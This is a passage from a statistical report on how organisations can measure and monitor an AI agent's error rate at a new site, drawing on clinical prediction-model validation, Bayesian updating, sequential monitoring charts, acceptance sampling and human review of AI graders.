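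Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) give a real example of this limit in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. They tested QRISK2, a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 British general practices. The confidence interval for its average AUROC was 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

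With very few sites, the prediction interval is too wide to be useful. For two sites, the multiplier is 12.71, so error rates of 2% and 5% would give an interval from almost zero to 99.9%. An adopter with so few sites has to estimate τ from other data, such as the records of similar agents.

Small samples at each site can hide real differences between sites. Suppose the five rates came from 100 checked cases each, and reviewers found 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8 errors. Chance alone would produce nearly as much variation, so the estimate of τ would be close to zero. The sites could still differ, because 100 cases each are too few to tell. IntHout and colleagues found 441 significant analyses with an estimate of zero variation between studies. When they assumed a small amount of variation instead, 75% of the prediction intervals included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

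### How far to trust the interval

Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. Snell and colleagues subtract two from the number of studies to get the degrees of freedom, while IntHout and colleagues subtract one. The software of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, can either subtract one or use the normal distribution. For the five sites, subtracting two gives a range of 0.5% to 22%, and the normal distribution gives 1.2% to 11.5%. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for subtracting two.

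Mátrai and colleagues also simulated thousands of analyses and measured how much of the true spread each 95% interval covered. With few studies, the intervals rarely covered close to 95%. For one method that met the 95% target on average, about 60% of the intervals based on five varied studies covered more than 99% of the spread, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. The usual formula did worse on average. In simulations resembling a published analysis of seven drug trials, the methods based on it covered 80% to 90%. An adopter can't tell whether its own interval is one of the many that are too wide or the few that are much too narrow.

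The upper end of 18% in the example is therefore approximate. It is reliable enough to show that an adopter shouldn't plan for exactly 3.7%, but the adopter shouldn't treat it as an exact limit, since a rate of 19% is also possible.

### A model tested in 24 groups of patients

The Covid-19 model from the previous section shows how wide a prediction interval can be even with a long record. It estimated a hospital patient's risk of death from only their age and any history of high blood pressure or heart disease. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 24 groups of patients, each from a single hospital, study or country.

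| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.34–0.66 |

The confidence interval for deaths lies entirely below 1, so the model clearly predicted too many deaths on average. But based on the published figures, about one new hospital in five would see more deaths than the model predicted. Multiplying every prediction by 0.65 to correct for the average would make the model underestimate deaths at these hospitals even more.

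The calibration slope was more consistent. Its entire prediction interval was well below 1, which means that predictions were too extreme nearly everywhere. An adopter could have expected this fault before seeing any local data, but would have been much less sure whether the predicted total of deaths would be too high or too low.

Some of the average error may come from the test itself. The model's developers hadn't published its intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, so de Jong and colleagues reconstructed it from a chart. A mistake in the intercept would shift the predictions in every group in the same direction, so it couldn't explain why the groups differed so much. Treatment and the virus also changed during the study, which ran until April 2021.

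A good average can hide equally large differences. Another model in the study averaged 0.96 observed deaths per predicted death over nine groups, which is almost perfect, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28. De Jong and colleagues concluded that even the most promising models needed local recalibration before routine use.

### Updating the estimate with local cases

Once reviewers have checked some of the new site's cases, the adopter can combine them with the evidence from earlier sites using Bayesian updating, which starts with a belief about the error rate and adjusts it as results come in. The starting belief is usually a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the adopter had already seen *a* errors and *b* correct cases.

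Suppose the adopter starts with Beta(2, 48). Its mean is 2/50, or 4%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.5% and 11%. Reviewers then check 200 random local cases and find 14 errors, or 7%. The update adds the errors to the first number and the correct cases to the second:

Beta(2 + 14, 48 + 186) = Beta(16, 234)

The new mean is 16/250, or 6.4%, and the new 95% range is about 3.7% to 9.7%. The mean is closer to the local 7% than to the original 4% because the 200 local cases count for four times as much as the 50 imaginary ones.

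This range covers the error rate at the site itself, so it doesn't need τ. Differences between sites affect it only through the starting belief, and their influence fades as local results accumulate. But the range is reliable only if the reviewers' judgements are correct and the 200 cases resemble those the agent will handle later.

### How much weight old sites deserve

The 25,000 checked cases from the five earlier sites count as only 50 in the starting belief, because adding all of them would treat the new site as if it had the same error rate as the earlier ones. The next table shows how this choice affects the estimate after 14 errors in 200 local cases.

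| Weight of earlier sites | Starting belief | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 7.4% |
| 50 cases | Beta(2, 48) | 6.4% |
| 200 cases | Beta(8, 192) | 5.5% |
| All 25,000 cases | Beta(1,050, 23,950) | 4.2% |

In the last row, the site's own results barely affect its expected error rate. The site would need thousands of checked cases before its own record could outweigh the records of the other sites, even if its agent was plainly doing worse.

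The differences between sites provide a reasonable weight. If *m* is the average rate at the earlier sites and *s* is the standard deviation expected for a new site's rate, the matching Beta distribution has a weight of

*m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1

cases. For the five sites, *m* is 4.2% and *s* is about 2.6 percentage points, which includes the uncertainty in the average. The weight is then about 58 cases, so Beta(2, 48) was close to what the evidence supports. If the sites had differed half as much, their record would have been worth about 230 cases. Checking another 100,000 cases at the same five sites would add almost nothing.

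The weight given to the old results also depends on whether the new site resembles the earlier ones. IntHout and colleagues stress that a prediction interval is valid only for settings similar to those already studied. The old results should therefore get less weight when the new site has different record software or an unusual case mix.

An adopter may instead want to leave out earlier sites that seem unlike its own. Without the site with the 8% error rate, the example's centre falls to 3.1% and its prediction interval narrows to 0.8% to 11%. Leaving that site out may be reasonable if it is a children's hospital and the new site treats only adults, but it is misleading if the adopter does so because the result was bad. Cochrane advises reviewers to decide before the analysis which characteristics to examine and to have at least ten studies for each, but the example has only five sites.

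Local results can also show that the starting belief was wrong. Fourteen errors in 200 cases is well within the range expected under Beta(2, 48). If reviewers had found 40 errors, the same arithmetic would give an estimate of 16.8%, lower than the 20% they observed. It would then be better to look for a missing rule or a broken data feed, and to stop using the earlier sites' record until someone finds the cause.

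### Estimates that need no checked answers

Checking cases takes experts' time, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the system's outputs alone. The simplest methods use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. If that confidence is well calibrated, its average over a set of cases equals the model's accuracy on them. Models tend to be overconfident, so these methods first have to use cases with known answers to correct the confidence.

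One version uses a confidence threshold. Suppose an agent was right in 97% of 1,000 checked cases at an earlier site. The developer sets the threshold at the confidence level the agent exceeded in 970 of those cases. If the agent exceeds it in only 930 of the first 1,000 cases at the new site, the estimated error rate there is 7%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, combined several methods of this kind and corrected confidence separately for each category of answer. They tested the combination on everyday photographs with artificial damage and on pictures of skin lesions from seven outside collections. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The errors were much larger for estimates of sensitivity (15.8 points) and of the share of positive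 results that were right (24.1 points).

An estimate that is off by three percentage points on average is good enough to show that a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%. It is little use for an agent that errs in about 3% of cases, because the uncertainty is as large as the error rate itself. Li and colleagues also studied only image models, whereas an agent may carry out 20 steps and act on the result without giving any probability that the whole task is right.

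These methods fail when the link between confidence and correctness changes. For example, an agent that doesn't know about a new company's refund limit will approve a $200 refund as confidently as it did at the last company. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes cases like this, in which the inputs look exactly as they did before but the model gets more answers wrong. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. Faulty data pipelines have a similar effect, since an agent may be very confident in an answer based on a medication list that is empty by mistake.

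Li and colleagues warn that accuracy can't in general be determined from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the sites are related. Their method works best when only the equipment or recording protocol has changed, and they advise against relying on it when the population or the meaning of the labels differs. For larger changes, they recommend checking a small labelled sample. *Audited Conformal Prediction* uses such a sample to learn how often the original model is right, and on which inputs. This can work better than retraining the model on a few local cases, because a flexible model may overfit a small sample.

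The same problem arises in industry. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) considers operators who have emissions measurements for one turbine and want to predict emissions from others running under different conditions. The operators can't judge from a prediction alone whether to trust it.

A second group of methods compares the answers of different models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites a version of this idea from 2004. If two models each err in 5% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other, they will disagree on 9.5% of cases. An adopter who saw that much disagreement could calculate an error rate of 5%. But models often make the same mistakes, as with the shared shortcuts described earlier. If half of each model's errors are shared, the models disagree on only 5% of cases, and the same calculation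 gives an error rate of 2.6%, about half the true figure.

Related methods estimate the error rates of several judges from their pattern of agreement. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) cites one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. That method also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed.

### Correcting an AI grader

A more dependable approach is to let an AI grader judge many cases and have people check a random sample of its judgements. The corrected estimate is

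grader's error rate on all cases + (people's error rate on the sample − grader's error rate on the sample).

Suppose the grader marks 8% of 5,000 cases as wrong. Reviewers check 200 of them at random, without seeing the grader's marks. The grader marked 16 of these as wrong, but the reviewers find 12 errors, because the grader marked 6 correct cases as wrong and missed 2 errors. The corrected estimate is 8% + (6% − 8%) = 6%. This estimate is unbiased even if the grader tends to mark too many or too few cases as wrong, as long as the reviewers are right and the sample is random.

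The grader may improve precision only modestly. With 8 disagreements in 200 cases, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the reviewers' results alone. Reviewers would have to check roughly 65 more cases to get the same improvement without the grader. If the grader and reviewers had disagreed on only 2 cases, one in each direction, the margin would have been about 1.5 points, equivalent to checking more than 900 cases in total by hand.

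The sample has to come from the new site. A grader that was accurate at an earlier company may also lack information about the new company's rules, and a correction from the old site would then carry the same mistake into the new estimate.

### Replaying past cases and running silently

A site can often measure the agent's error rate on its own cases before the agent acts on live ones. The quickest way is to give the agent past cases, with the information available at the time, and compare its decisions with the answers that turned out to be right. Testing a few hundred cases may take only days, and the site can include rare but important cases that would otherwise take months to appear.

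Replay tends to make the agent look better than it is. Past records may contain information that staff added after the decision, such as a final diagnosis or a note about a refund. Past records are also often more complete than live data, as in the studies of data pipelines described earlier. A site therefore has to restore each record to its state at the moment of the decision, which some record systems can't do.

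Past staff decisions are sometimes wrong too. Suppose staff were wrong in 5% of past yes-or-no cases and the agent is wrong in 3%, independently. The two will disagree on about 8% of cases, and a site that treated every disagreement as the agent's error would report more than twice the true error rate. Reviewing the disagreements corrects most of this overestimate, but it misses cases that both got wrong.

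Silent running is closer to real use because the agent receives live local data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, for the first six months of 2024. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Clinicians couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't affect how long patients stayed.

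This separation matters because a useful system changes the outcomes it predicts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully, some of the predicted events won't happen, and the model will seem wrong. Silent running may be a site's last chance to measure errors without this effect.

A site can also use the results to decide how to set up the system. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in Britain's National Health Service ran an X-ray system silently and used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents.

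Agents are harder to run silently than prediction models. A prediction model gives one score, but an agent may send an email, wait for the reply and then decide what to do. In silent running the agent can't send the email, so the site has to stop the test there, simulate a reply or use the reply a staff member received to a different question. The site can still measure how often the agent retrieves the right record or chooses the right first action, but it can't fully measure errors in later steps or how well the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

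Silent running also cannot show how staff will respond to the agent's outputs, because the outputs are hidden from them. Once staff can see the outputs, they may correct many of the agent's errors or accept bad advice. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as a step before experiments that measure whether patients do better, partly because such experiments are expensive.

There is little agreement on how to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide variation in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance for health care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that preparing such a study in the United States typically requires an ethics review, a ruling on whether the system counts as a medical device, and checks for bias between groups of patients.

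### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on the hospital's own past data, run it silently, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests after launch. They want these local tests to replace success elsewhere as the main test of a model.

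Their main argument is that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. They say patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in all three, one would have to ask how. They add that researchers often choose external validation data because the data are available, rather than because they represent the places where hospitals will use the model. Repeated testing also catches later changes, which a single study elsewhere can't.

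This argument seems to apply even more strongly to agents than to prediction models, because agents also depend on local tools and instructions. Many models reach hospitals with little evidence from other sites. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict breathing problems around surgery, and only 9 had tested a model at a different institution. Lee and colleagues expect models to come into use sooner through local development and adaptation than through wide deployment of a single version.

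But hospitals have little experience of doing this routinely. Youssef and colleagues borrow the idea from machine learning operations, the engineering practice of continuously testing and updating models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review that found this practice was still immature in health care and that most of the evidence for automatic retraining came from past or simulated data. It also reports that 84% of published frameworks for introducing AI covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after launch.

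The proposal is also much more burdensome for small sites. Suppose each round of testing requires experts to check 200 cases, at 15 minutes per case. That takes 50 hours whatever the size of the site. A hospital department with 1,000 cases a week could collect them in a day, and four rounds a year would cover 1.5% of its cases. A practice with 20 cases a week would need ten weeks for each round, and four rounds would cover 77% of its cases, so the agent might save little or no work.

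Rare outcomes make this worse. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that call for at least 100 to 200 patients with the less common outcome when testing a prediction model. If 2% of patients have the disease, the test needs 5,000 to 10,000 patients in total. Even well-resourced researchers often fall short. Debray and colleagues cite a review in which 79% of published tests of Covid-19 models included fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

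Small sites can therefore benefit most from other sites' results. If the practice checks 50 cases and finds 3 errors, its own data are compatible with a true error rate between about 1.3% and 17%. Combining these results with a Beta(2, 48) prior gives a mean of 5% and a range of 1.7% to 10%. The evidence from other sites lowers the upper limit by more than a third, provided that the practice resembles those sites.

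## How much checking a new site warrants

An organisation can check an agent's cases to catch individual errors before they do harm, or to find out how often the agent errs. Catching errors means reviewing every risky case in time to change the outcome. Measuring the error rate takes only a random sample, which reviewers can look at days later.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs *c*, an error does harm *h*, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors. Checking every case then pays if the agent's error rate is above

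break-even error rate = *c* / (*h* × *d*).

If a check costs $5, an error does $400 of harm, and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 5 / (400 × 0.8), or about 1.6%.

| Error rate | Expected cost per case, no checks | Expected cost per case, all checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.00 | $5.80 |
| 1.6% | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| 3% | $12.00 | $7.40 |
| 6% | $24.00 | $9.80 |

With these fixed costs, checking half of the cases is never the cheapest choice. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar all-or-nothing rule for factories, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each, although only 0.015% were faulty and each faulty one cost $30 to fix. The break-even rate was 1%, so the tests wasted almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. In a department store, a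 check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The error rate of 0.1% was above the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked everything.

Deming's rule assumes that the error rate is stable. Papadakis, a quality engineer who applied it to several manufacturing cases in the 1980s, stressed that the factory must monitor the process continuously and keep out batches made while it was out of control. In several of his cases, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A new agent, like a new supplier, has no local record to show that its error rate is stable. According to Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, manufacturers commonly accept trusted suppliers' goods without inspection but inspect every unit from a new or untrusted supplier until the situation improves.

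The costs of a wrong guess also favour close checking at first. The five hypothetical sites in the previous section gave a range of 0.7% to 18% for a new site's error rate. There is only about an 11% chance that the rate is below 1.6%, where checking would cost more than it saves. If the rate turned out to be 1%, checking the first 250 cases would waste about $450. If it turned out to be 6%, leaving them unchecked would cost about $3,550 more than checking them.

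Reviewers can also do harm by overturning correct decisions. If they overturn 0.5% of the agent's correct decisions, and each reversal does $400 of harm, the break-even rate rises from 1.6% to 2.2%.

The formula works best when applied to each kind of case separately. The earlier agent errs in 2% of routine cases and 12% of complex ones, or 3% overall. If an error does only $200 of harm, the break-even rate is 3.1%, so a site that looked only at the overall rate would check nothing. But each check of a complex case would, on average, save $14 more than it cost.

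### Harms that have no price or cannot be undone

It's hard to put a price on a death or a leaked psychiatric record, so an organisation can instead calculate what it would pay for each error caught, which is *c* / (error rate × *d*). If 0.1% of cases contain a potentially fatal error, a $5 check with an 80% catch rate costs $6,250 per error caught. Most hospitals would surely pay that to prevent a fatal dose, but few would pay it to correct a misspelt street name.

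The harm in the formula should include harm to patients and customers, who don't pay for the checks and may never learn that the organisation skipped them. One $40,000 error also adds as much to the expected cost as a hundred $400 errors, though a small firm might survive only the smaller ones.

For irreversible actions, the timing of a check matters more than the share of cases checked. If an agent deletes a database and a reviewer notices an hour later, the reviewer can record the error but is too late to prevent it. A person needs to approve such actions beforehand, unless the organisation is willing to accept the loss.

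Factory inspectors have long treated dangerous defects separately from others. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines a critical defect as one likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on a product, or to stop a major item such as a ship from functioning. Inspectors tighten or relax their checks for each class of defect independently, so a good record on minor defects doesn't excuse a bad record on critical ones.

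### What a clean record proves

If reviewers check *n* random cases and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. At an error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 100 clean cases, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 3%, and after 300, as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take 30,000 clean cases. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same point about tests before launch: a test suite that produces no critical failures doesn't prove that their probability is zero.

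The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), which is 1.25% for 300 cases with no detected errors.

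In the $5 example, where reviewers catch 80% of errors, a site would need 240 cases in a row with no errors found to be confident that its error rate was below break-even. If reviewers found one error, it would need about 380 cases in total. Many useful agents have error rates above this break-even point, so for them the practical task is to notice when the rate rises.

### How long a doubled error rate goes unnoticed

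Suppose a site expects an error rate of 3% and wants to know if the true rate is 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The standard formula for the number of cases it has to check is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.03)]²,

which gives 257, close to the 250 cases in a Utah rule that the next section describes. The site would raise the alarm if reviewers found 13 or more errors among them.

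The time this takes depends on the share of cases that reviewers check. The table assumes 200 cases a day.

| Share checked | Time to check 257 cases | Cases handled by then | Extra errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 days | 257 | 8 |
| 20% | 6.4 days | 1,285 | 39 |
| 5% | 26 days | 5,140 | 154 |
| 1% | 129 days | 25,700 | 771 |

The extra errors are those above the expected 3%. With full checking, reviewers would also catch most of them, but with 5% sampling nearly all would take effect. At $400 per error, the 154 extra errors would cause about $62,000 of harm before the site had good evidence of a problem.

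Smaller rises in the error rate take much longer to detect. Telling 4% from 3% takes nearly 2,000 checked cases, or more than six months at ten a day. A site should decide how large a rise it needs to notice, and how soon, before choosing a sampling rate. Checking a fixed percentage of cases, such as 5%, gives a busy site plenty of evidence but a quiet site almost none.

### Looking at the results every day

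Few managers would wait for the 257th case before looking at the results. If they run an ordinary statistical test every day and act on the first significant result, they will raise too many false alarms, because each test gives chance another opportunity. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the risk when researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data from a clinical trial at the 5% level, even though the treatment has no effect:

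| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The chance reaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of tests. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains the same problem for companies that compare versions of a website.

Sequential tests let reviewers check the results daily by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In one simple version, a site starts with a score of 1. Reviewers multiply the score by 2 for each error they find (because errors are twice as likely at a rate of 6% as at 3%) and by 0.969 for each correct case (0.94 / 0.97). They raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 3% or lower, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often reviewers check it. If the rate is 6% from the start, the alarm comes after an average of about 270 checked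 cases.

This test suits a launch better than a long deployment. During months of good performance the score shrinks towards zero, and the agent must then perform badly for a long time before the score recovers. After 1,000 checked cases at a 3% error rate, it would typically take more than 1,000 further checks for a doubling of that rate to trigger the alarm.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. To look for the same doubling, a site adds 22 points for each error and subtracts 1 for each correct case. It raises the alarm at 127 points, which takes at least six errors close together. By approximate calculation, the chart gives one false alarm per about 7,000 checked cases if the error rate stays at 3%. It detects a rise to 6% after an average of about 280 checks and a rise to 12% after about 75, so a site can catch a severe problem without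 waiting to complete a fixed sample.

At ten checks a day, that rate produces about one false alarm every two years. At 200 a day, it produces one every five weeks. A site that checks everything may therefore need a higher threshold, but real problems would then take longer to detect.

A third method, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the error rate after every case, with a 95% chance that all of the ranges contain the true rate. The site can stop checking as soon as the range is narrow enough, but the ranges are wider than ordinary confidence intervals for the same number of cases. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses confidence sequences to raise an alarm only when a model's performance has become significantly worse. A site that tested for any change in its inputs would also get alarms about harmless changes.

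Newer methods reduce the number of cases that people need to check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) extends the use of human checks to correct an AI grader. The grader judges every case, and the method randomly selects which ones to send to a person, within a long-run budget. The resulting range for the error rate remains valid whenever the site stops checking.

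Which error rate a site tracks affects how quickly it can detect a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the average error since launch, which a late change affects only slowly. If an agent errs in 3% of its first 10,000 cases and 6% of the next 1,000, its average since launch is only 3.3%. A CUSUM chart would probably have signaled the increase by then if reviewers were checking every case.

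### Schedules that tighten and relax

Factories have used schedules that adapt to results since at least the Second World War. In acceptance sampling, inspectors check a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The Department of Defense's 1989 standard starts with normal inspection. Tightened inspection makes it harder for a batch to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. The rules for switching are as follows:

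| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject 2 batches out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
| Normal | Reduced | 10 batches in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced | Normal | A batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened | Stopped | 5 batches in total fail during tightened inspection |

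After a stop, inspection resumes only once the producer has taken corrective action, and then at the tightened level.

The Pentagon has since cancelled the standard, but the current international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has the same levels. The new edition adds an option to skip inspecting randomly chosen batches from producers with a consistently good record. ISO says the method also applies to records and administrative procedures, which are closer to what agents produce.

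Under such a schedule, a site where an agent handles 1,000 cases a week might check 80 at random and count the week as failed if more than 5 contain errors. A week would fail about 3% of the time if the agent's error rate were 3%, and 35% of the time if it were 6%. One failed week is therefore weak evidence, but the rule of two failures in five weeks separates the rates much better. It would trigger closer checking about 1% of the time at an error rate of 3% and 57% of the time at 6%.

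Acceptance sampling fits agents imperfectly. A factory can hold back a failed batch, but an agent may already have sent the emails and paid the claims by the time its work is checked. The 1989 standard also requires each batch to consist, as far as practicable, of one type of item made under essentially the same conditions. If the vendor updates the agent midweek, that week's work therefore counts as two batches.

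*Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) explains that inspectors originally used acceptance sampling to sort good batches from bad, rather than to estimate quality, and argues that modern sampling should do both. It adds that routine sampling of finished goods has been disappearing from industry, though regulators still require it in fields such as medicines and food. Deming thought acceptance sampling wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. His criticism applies to errors serious enough to justify checking every case. For less serious errors, a small sample is still the most practical way to find out whether the error rate has changed.

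### Cases that need their own samples

A random sample contains few examples of rare cases. If 2% of a hospital's cases involve children, a sample of 300 will include about six. Even if the agent makes no errors on those six and very few in the whole sample, its error rate in children could still be almost 40%.

The rule of three also applies within subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to monitoring the safety of medicines, gives age and sex groups as examples. To show that the agent errs in fewer than 3% of children's cases, the hospital needs about 100 children's cases with no errors. It would have to check 5,000 random cases to get that many, so it should select children's cases directly. It can then use the weighted sum from earlier to combine the groups' error rates, weighting each rate by the group's true share of cases.

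Sampling groups separately saves the most effort when some groups affect the result much more than others. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) directs experts' checks to the groups whose possible mistakes would most affect the result. In the paper's experiments, this method typically needed fewer checks than other methods that let people examine results continually. The gains are small when the groups are alike.

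Many sites prefer to check the cases an agent marks as uncertain. This can be a good way to catch errors, but it doesn't show how many errors are in the unflagged cases. Suppose an agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases, which contain 18 of the errors. Reviewers who check only the flagged cases will miss the other 12. If the agent makes 40 unflagged errors at a new site instead of 12, and the flagged cases still contain 18, the reviewers' records will look the same.

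Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine both kinds of check. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. The agent, or a separate verifier, gives each decision a confidence score.
2. An expert checks every decision below a threshold, and a small random share of those above it.
3. When the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly.
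4. When a random check finds an error above the threshold, the threshold rises a lot, because that error probably stands for many that nobody saw.

For example, a site might want at most 10% of the agent's errors to escape review, and spot-check 5% of high-confidence decisions. Each error found by a spot check then moves the confidence threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold. In the long run, the share of errors that escape settles at 10% even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, although experts then have more decisions to check.

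The guarantee takes a long time to become useful when errors are rare. With typical settings, a site may need about 400 errors before the method ensures that the share of errors that go unchecked is within ten percentage points of the target. At an error rate of 3%, that takes more than 13,000 cases. Gibbs and colleagues offer another version for rare errors, which limits unchecked errors as a share of all cases. Their safety tests used datasets in which 21% and 30% of the AI responses were unsafe, much higher rates than most deployed agents would have.

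*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a related method that controls the error rate within each category, not only on average. It removed the need for expert review of up to 70% of AI-labelled cells in tissue images. Its guarantee also holds only in the long run.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Most of these methods assume the reviewer's judgement is correct, a limitation that Gibbs and colleagues and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* both acknowledge. When reviewers miss errors, an agent looks more accurate than it is, and changes in its error rate are harder to detect. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, true error rates of 3% and 6% appear as 2.4% and 4.8%, and telling them apart takes about 324 checks instead of 257.

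A change in how carefully people review can also hide a change in the agent's error rate. Suppose reviewers caught every error at launch but now catch only half because they are tired or bored. An agent whose error rate has doubled from 3% to 6% will still appear to err in 3% of cases. Fatigue is a plausible risk especially when people check every case, because 200 cases a day at five minutes each take nearly 17 hours, most of it spent confirming that nothing is wrong. There is little direct evidence on how quickly reviewers of AI agents tire, so a site would have to measure this itself.

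One way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss is to have two people review some of the same cases without seeing each other's results. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* recommends doing this periodically, along with using written rubrics and a procedure for resolving disagreements. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 15 of the second's 18, which suggests that the first catches about 83% of errors and that there are about 24 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because errors that one reviewer misses tend to be hard for the other to see too.

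A site can also slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures attention directly, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own.

### An interviewing agent and its two reviewers

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) is a rare account of how these problems arise in practice. It covers a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings, well under 1% of the interviews, and scored each one on nine kinds of problem, such as delays, frozen video and poorly structured conversation.

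One reviewer scored every batch. A second joined in May and scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The stricter reviewer's arrival made the agent's average score look flat. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the average had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

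A single correction for strictness would not have worked, because the second reviewer was much harsher than the first about delays but agreed about frozen video. This is probably because rating delays requires a judgement of degree, while spotting frozen video doesn't. The second reviewer also flagged critical failures in fewer interviews, 2.0% compared with the first reviewer's 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving some of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer from batch to batch. AI graders need the same treatment, since a new version is in effect a new reviewer.

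The scoring form also had gaps, since a form that covers only known problems can miss new ones. When a version still in testing got worse in May and June, the reviewer's overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the nine detailed scores barely changed.

The agent's performance also changed when the firm's records showed no new release. The largest jump in its adjusted score came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded release. The cause could have been an unrecorded change of settings, a silent update by the model's vendor or a different mix of candidates. At this rate of unexplained change, after about five weeks the firm could no longer tell from its existing evidence whether the agent had changed by as much as it did at the largest release. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, because it rests on 14 batches and a few sudden jumps.

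Zhang and Esposito also derive a formula for how often to check. When each batch is large enough to give a precise result, the best interval is

√(2 × cost of a batch / (cost of acting on outdated evidence × rate of drift)).

The interval between batches should double if a batch costs four times as much, and halve if the agent drifts four times as fast. The firm paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month, but the study had no estimate of what outdated evidence cost the firm, so it doesn't give a best interval.

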